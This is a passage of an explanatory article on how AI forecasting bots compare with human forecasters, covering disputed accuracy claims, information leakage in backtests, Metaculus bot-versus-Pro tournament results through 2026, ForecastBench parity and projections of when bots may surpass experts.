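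They used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as the crowd, reasoning that a crowd is usually better than any one person in it. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events, answered invalid questions instead of rejecting them, and sometimes gave inconsistent probabilities. They still thought it was wrong to call AI forecasting subhuman overall.

The result looks weaker in Brier scores, where lower is better. According to Metaculus, 539 scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. The bot beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a correction that adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities with one formula, usually moving them away from 50%. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objects that the same correction might have improved the crowd's forecasts too.

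FutureSearch develops AI forecasting systems, and it disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. It also withdrew one of its criticisms of 539 after readers pointed out that it had misread the method. At the time, it thought AI could beat experienced forecasters but was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to a forecaster in Metaculus's top 2%.

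A retest by Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, was more damaging. A commenter quoted it on the forum LessWrong, under the version of the announcement titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Halawi ran the developers' code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. In this retest, 539 scored 0.195 (lower is better), about halfway between the crowd's 0.141 and the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. One reader thought the result was so bad that someone else should check Halawi's method too, which is fair.

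### How later information gets into a backtest

The developers of 539 tried to give it only articles from before a cutoff date. One of the 177 test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. To test the cutoff, a LessWrong commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from April 2024.

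After a comment by a user called AdamK, probably co-author Adam Khoja, the critic looked again and confirmed that the code also checked the "last updated" dates shown on pages, but doubted that those dates were reliable.

Removing edited articles wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one article from 2023 predicted an attack and another dismissed the idea. If the attack happens, people will read and link to the first article more, so a search engine may rank it higher. A bot that reads the top results will then get a hint about the outcome, even though nobody has edited either article.

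The AI model itself can also contain later information. The developers took October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, but Halawi found that the model could identify Mike Johnson as Speaker of the US House, a post he took at the end of that month. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leaks like these make it hard to trust claims that AI matches or beats human forecasters. They add that even a test without leaks may be a poor measure of real-world forecasting ability.

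A Metaculus team member invited the developers, or anyone else, to enter a bot in the live tournaments and offered to cover the cost of running it. The team member doubted that a bot with a single prompt could compete. Metaculus's own single-prompt bot then won the bot tournament in early 2025, but finished behind all ten Pros.

### The AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful claim. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents, usually running o3, research a question separately. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to resolve them. The system then recalibrates the forecast with Platt scaling.

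Alur and colleagues tested the system on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and compared its forecasts with the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question. On 498 questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110. On an updated set of 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.09), so they called the performance of the system and the superforecasters statistically indistinguishable.

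FutureSearch had criticised an earlier paper led by Philipp Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, for claiming that a crowd of AI models was as good as a human crowd. That paper used 31 questions, and its margin for treating two forecasters as equal was so wide that the human crowd would also have counted as equal to someone who always answered 50%. The AIA result is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of questions and the scores are close.

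Results on other tests were less favorable to the system. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, it scored 0.075 when given the market price and 0.085 without it, while the superforecasters scored 0.074. Alur and colleagues also built a test they considered harder, with 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets. On that test, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, but a weighted average of the two did better than either, at 0.106.

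Leakage was a problem here too. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a company's shares as of July 2024, it returned the price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results gave away later information. Removing every forecast flagged by their automated detector raised the system's Brier score by only 0.0002, far less than its 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters on the 498 questions. But in a manual check, the detector caught 16 leaks and missed 9, so some leaks probably remained.

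They also showed that a backtest can mislead badly. One open model from OpenAI seemed to be the best they tried on the market questions, until they found that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

Alur and colleagues addressed FutureSearch's complaint about one-sided corrections by applying Platt scaling to the superforecasters as well. Their system stayed ahead even with the correction that helped the superforecasters most. They also ran a live test in August 2025 on 64 markets that closed within days. The system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions. They wrote that ForecastBench is relatively easy, that they had tested only yes/no questions, and that high-stakes decisions still need human oversight.

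Metaculus said this report had done the best job of the parity claims it reviewed, but it remained unconvinced because of the leakage and because the live test was small and included no superforecasters. It also argued that claims of parity contradict the live leaderboards, including its own. That goes too far, because the AIA Forecaster could be well ahead of the models on those leaderboards. The leaderboards mostly rank AI models with simple prompts, and Metaculus itself estimates that good scaffolding (the code around a model that handles search, repeated forecasts and so on) helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

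Metaculus runs a rival benchmark, so it has a reason to prefer live tournaments. Alur and colleagues had criticised that benchmark for offering only 48 questions for comparing AI with humans, and for including some they considered irrelevant to policy or economics, such as those about podcast rankings. The figure of 48 matches the number of yes/no questions in the first quarter of 2025.

Both sides have a point. Backtesting allows hundreds of questions but any leak favours the AI, while live tests avoid leaks but yield only about a hundred questions with Pro forecasts per season. Comparing AI scores on new questions with old superforecaster scores doesn't solve this either. Hatch complained that ForecastBench's human forecasts were two years old and that today's models were answering completely different questions.

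Even if the AIA result is exactly right, it doesn't show that the system would match the Pros. Superforecasters are a different group, and the Pros' lead in 2025 was largest on multiple-choice questions, which the AIA Forecaster wasn't built to answer. Beating the public wouldn't show it either. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

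### The missing comparison from autumn 2025

Metaculus held another bot tournament in the autumn of 2025, by then under the name FutureEval, and surveyed 39 of the developers afterwards. It has published no score comparing the Pros with the bots for that season. In its review of AI forecasting, which covers work up to May 2026, Metaculus says the Pros had won every comparison it had run and lists four, the last from the second quarter of 2025. It also calls the tournament that began in January 2026 the fifth in the series, although it would be the sixth if the autumn one counted.

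The simplest explanation is that Metaculus didn't run a Pro comparison that autumn. But the review says that Pros forecast some of the bots' questions "each season", and it gives no reason for the missing result.

The bots seem to have changed a lot that season. Many developers had avoided the most expensive models earlier in the year, but 34 of the 39 in the survey used a leading model. The five best bots with elaborate scaffolding beat a simple comparison bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Without Pro forecasts on the same questions, it is unclear from these gains how much of the 20-point gap was left.

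## 2026: the gap between the Pros and the best bots nearly closes

The Pros won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but the next published comparison was almost a draw. The tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus published the results on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

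Metaculus reported that the bot team averaged −1.25 against the Pro team, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The two published intervals imply an improvement of about 19 points since 2025, give or take 9, which is too large for luck to plausibly explain. The new interval is also less than half as wide as the previous one, with about the same number of questions, so scores varied much less from question to question. The bot team was probably making fewer big mistakes.

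The bots improved on every type of question:

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 (63 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 (21 questions) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 (9 questions) |
| All | −20.0 | −1.25 (99 questions) |

The numeric row leaves out six questions, probably because their answers could only be whole numbers. There were fewer multiple-choice questions than before, which helped the bots slightly. With the spring mix of question types, their 2025 score would have been about −19 instead of −20.

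The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had an even chance on each question, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. But winning more questions doesn't make the Pros better forecasters overall, because many of the bots' wins were larger. Suppose the Pros give an event a 3% chance and the bots give it 8%. The Pros gain about 5 points if it doesn't happen and lose 98 if it does. If events like this happen one time in 20, the two sides score about equally well, even though the Pros win 95% of the questions.

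One upset can also decide a close season. In early 2025 the Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a contest for human users, while bots gave it 81%. The Pros knew that the two bots they were watching ranked 277th and 299th. The bots hadn't found their own rankings, and their forecasts only reflected optimism about AI, but a bot did make the top 100. A question like that is worth 475 points, which moves a 99-question average by almost five.

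### The summer result

The summer comparison, which Wilson published on 1 December 2026, was even closer. The bot team averaged −0.26 (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1, so either side could have been several points better. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784).

The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided. It is the chance that the Pros would lead by at least as much as they did if the teams were equally good. The summer p-value is two-sided, so it also counts equally large leads for the bots. The two-sided p-value for spring would be about 0.49.

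The two results average about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to +2. That range rules out a Pro lead as large as those of 2025, but a small one is still quite possible, so the results don't prove that the teams are equal.

### Why most Pros still outranked the best bot in spring

In the spring individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the tenth finished below the two best bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas. By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot, and bots held four of the top ten places.

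The teams could be level in spring even though nearly every Pro beat the best bot, probably because combining forecasts helps the bots more. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 points in the spring individual rankings and scored −4.5 against the Pro team, which would put the Pro team at about 25 on the individual scale and the bot team at about 24. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 individually, so combining their forecasts added only two or three points. Six of the ten bots on the team made the published top 20, with an average of 18, and the other four had lower totals. Combining the bots' forecasts therefore probably added six points or more.

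The bots may gain more from a median because their mistakes differ more. The Pros read each other's arguments, so their forecasts may have less independent error for a median to remove. This is an inference from the scores, and it is open to doubt because many of the leading bots used similar OpenAI models and probably shared some mistakes too.

Adding bots to a team didn't always improve its score. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

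The individual rankings are also a rough guide because they use total score, which penalises bots that miss questions. In spring, Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions. Luck also affects the rankings, especially as the number of bots grew from 173 to 274 between the two seasons.

### Newer models and better scaffolding

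Spring was the first season in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten. The best one, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th. The best simple Metac Bot had come 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 14th of 134 that autumn. Metaculus takes this as evidence that scaffolding is improving.

Scaffolding probably explains only part of the top bots' lead over the Metac Bots. Some of the lead may come from newer models, because Metac Bots keep the same model for a whole season, while other developers can switch partway through. Among the developers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Relative to the size of the field, 18th of 173 is no worse than 14th of 134, so most of the simple bots' decline against the field had already happened by autumn 2025.

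The survey can't separate these causes. Using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score, at 0.42, but none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significant after it corrected for the number of tests. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* recommends improving a bot's research before its reasoning, starting with a better way to read web pages.

The evidence that longer reasoning helps is cleaner. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so they are not fully independent.

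GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, uses several news and search services. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question and has an AI model read them. Like most strong bots, it combines several forecasts. Hobbyists build elaborate systems too, and they made seven of the top ten bots. The seven best bots overall included pgodzinai, which had faced the Pros alone in late 2024.

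### Whether the comparison is fair

The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots had only the last hour and a half. This probably mattered little, because the shared deadline meant the Pros couldn't use news that came out after the bots had finished. A Pro who forecast on the first day had to update the forecast to account for later events, while the bots always started with the latest news.

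The Pros had a bigger advantage in being able to see each other's forecasts and comments, while the bots worked separately until Metaculus combined their answers. That is fair if the test is meant to help a client choose between a panel and a set of bots, because the Pros normally work this way, but it handicaps the bots if the test is meant to show whether AI reasons as well as people.

Numeric questions could favour the bots. Metaculus once asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, but the question originally allowed fractions. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, producing a row of spikes. This raised their scores without making their forecasts better. People have to draw their forecasts on a screen, so they can't easily do the same.

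When Metaculus finds a problem like this, it converts the question so that only whole numbers count. If it missed any, part of the bots' lead on numeric questions would not be real. On the 72 yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the bots averaged about −2.8.

Metaculus's system still rejected the worst numeric forecasts, but humans can't submit those either. This mainly affected bots running weaker models, so it probably made little difference to a team of the ten best bots.

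### The model leaderboard and the June 2027 projection

Metaculus also runs its Metac Bots on most of its open questions and ranks them on a public leaderboard, *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. It scores each model's skill by comparing the models' accuracy on shared questions, with GPT-4o set at zero.

In mid-2026 the scores were:

| Forecaster | Skill score |
|---|---|
| Pros | 36.0 |
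| Community Prediction | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 |

The best simple bot was 3 points behind the public crowd and 16 behind the Pros. The two human scores are running averages over every question shared with the bots since the first model joined, so they don't show how well either group is forecasting now.

In May 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* extended the trend in a straight line and projected that simple bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a 16-point gap would take about 18 months to close. The 18 months start in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, because the trend uses the models' release dates.

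The projection is roughly consistent with that spring's tournament, in which the bot team was already nearly level with the Pros. The projection is for a single bot with a simple prompt, while the tournament tested ten of the best custom bots together. Metaculus had estimated that good scaffolding adds 5 to 11 points, and in spring, using ten bots instead of only the top one added about 3 more. Together these would close most of a 16-point gap, but the sums are approximate because the scores come from different sets of questions.

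Metaculus said the date could be wrong because progress could speed up or level off, better scaffolding could bring the date forward, and the Pros' own use of AI could push it back.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus says the Metaculus Cup is its most popular tournament for humans. Bots can enter but can't win prizes. They compete against members of the public, some of them very good, rather than the Pro team.

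In the Spring 2026 Cup, a Metac Bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 participants, in the top 3%. But many people answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also came 33rd, below the median.

Custom bots did much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the same Cup. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI. Bots held five of the top ten places.

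De Neufville compared these results to exhibition matches, which seems fair given how much a Cup rewards constant updating. The results still show that bots can compete with very committed human forecasters under the same public rules.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses superforecasters as its human standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with them. The institute had previously projected parity for November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

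The top AI system, Cassi, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would appear 41% of the time. The institute interpreted its results as parity. The comparison still relies on superforecaster scores from 2024, adjusted for question difficulty, whereas Metaculus's Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same week.

ForecastBench also shows some AI systems the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that these systems may do little more than repeat that price, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and market prices. It adds that Good Judgment's clients don't ask questions like whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection about copying is serious. *The Copier Line* found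 that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they saw, and none did demonstrably better. Metaculus avoids this problem by hiding its crowd's forecast from the bots.

### Will the bots pull ahead?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He cites ForecastBench and a 16 September article in The Economist about the Metaculus Cup. The article claimed that AI beats some of the best human forecasters, which is weaker than saying it matches the best.

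Alexander also put general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026. That is about half a year earlier than Metaculus's projection. Alexander says researchers still need to test AI on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

De Neufville is more cautious. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He argues that speed can make up for weaker judgement, because AI can look up base rates and analyse evidence that a person would have to skip. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also thinks some of the bots' weaknesses, such as trouble reading certain web pages, will be easy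 to fix. He works with Preseen, which had two bots on the spring team, so he has an interest in their success.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting. The Pro comparisons are consistent with that prediction, since the best bots have nearly caught up with the Pros but have not outperformed them. But the prediction looks less safe than it did when the bots were 20 points behind.

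A single season may not be enough to show whether the bots are better than the Pros. Given how much the scores varied in spring and summer, the bots would have needed a lead of about four to six points for the result to be statistically significant. If they are only slightly better, it could take several seasons to tell.
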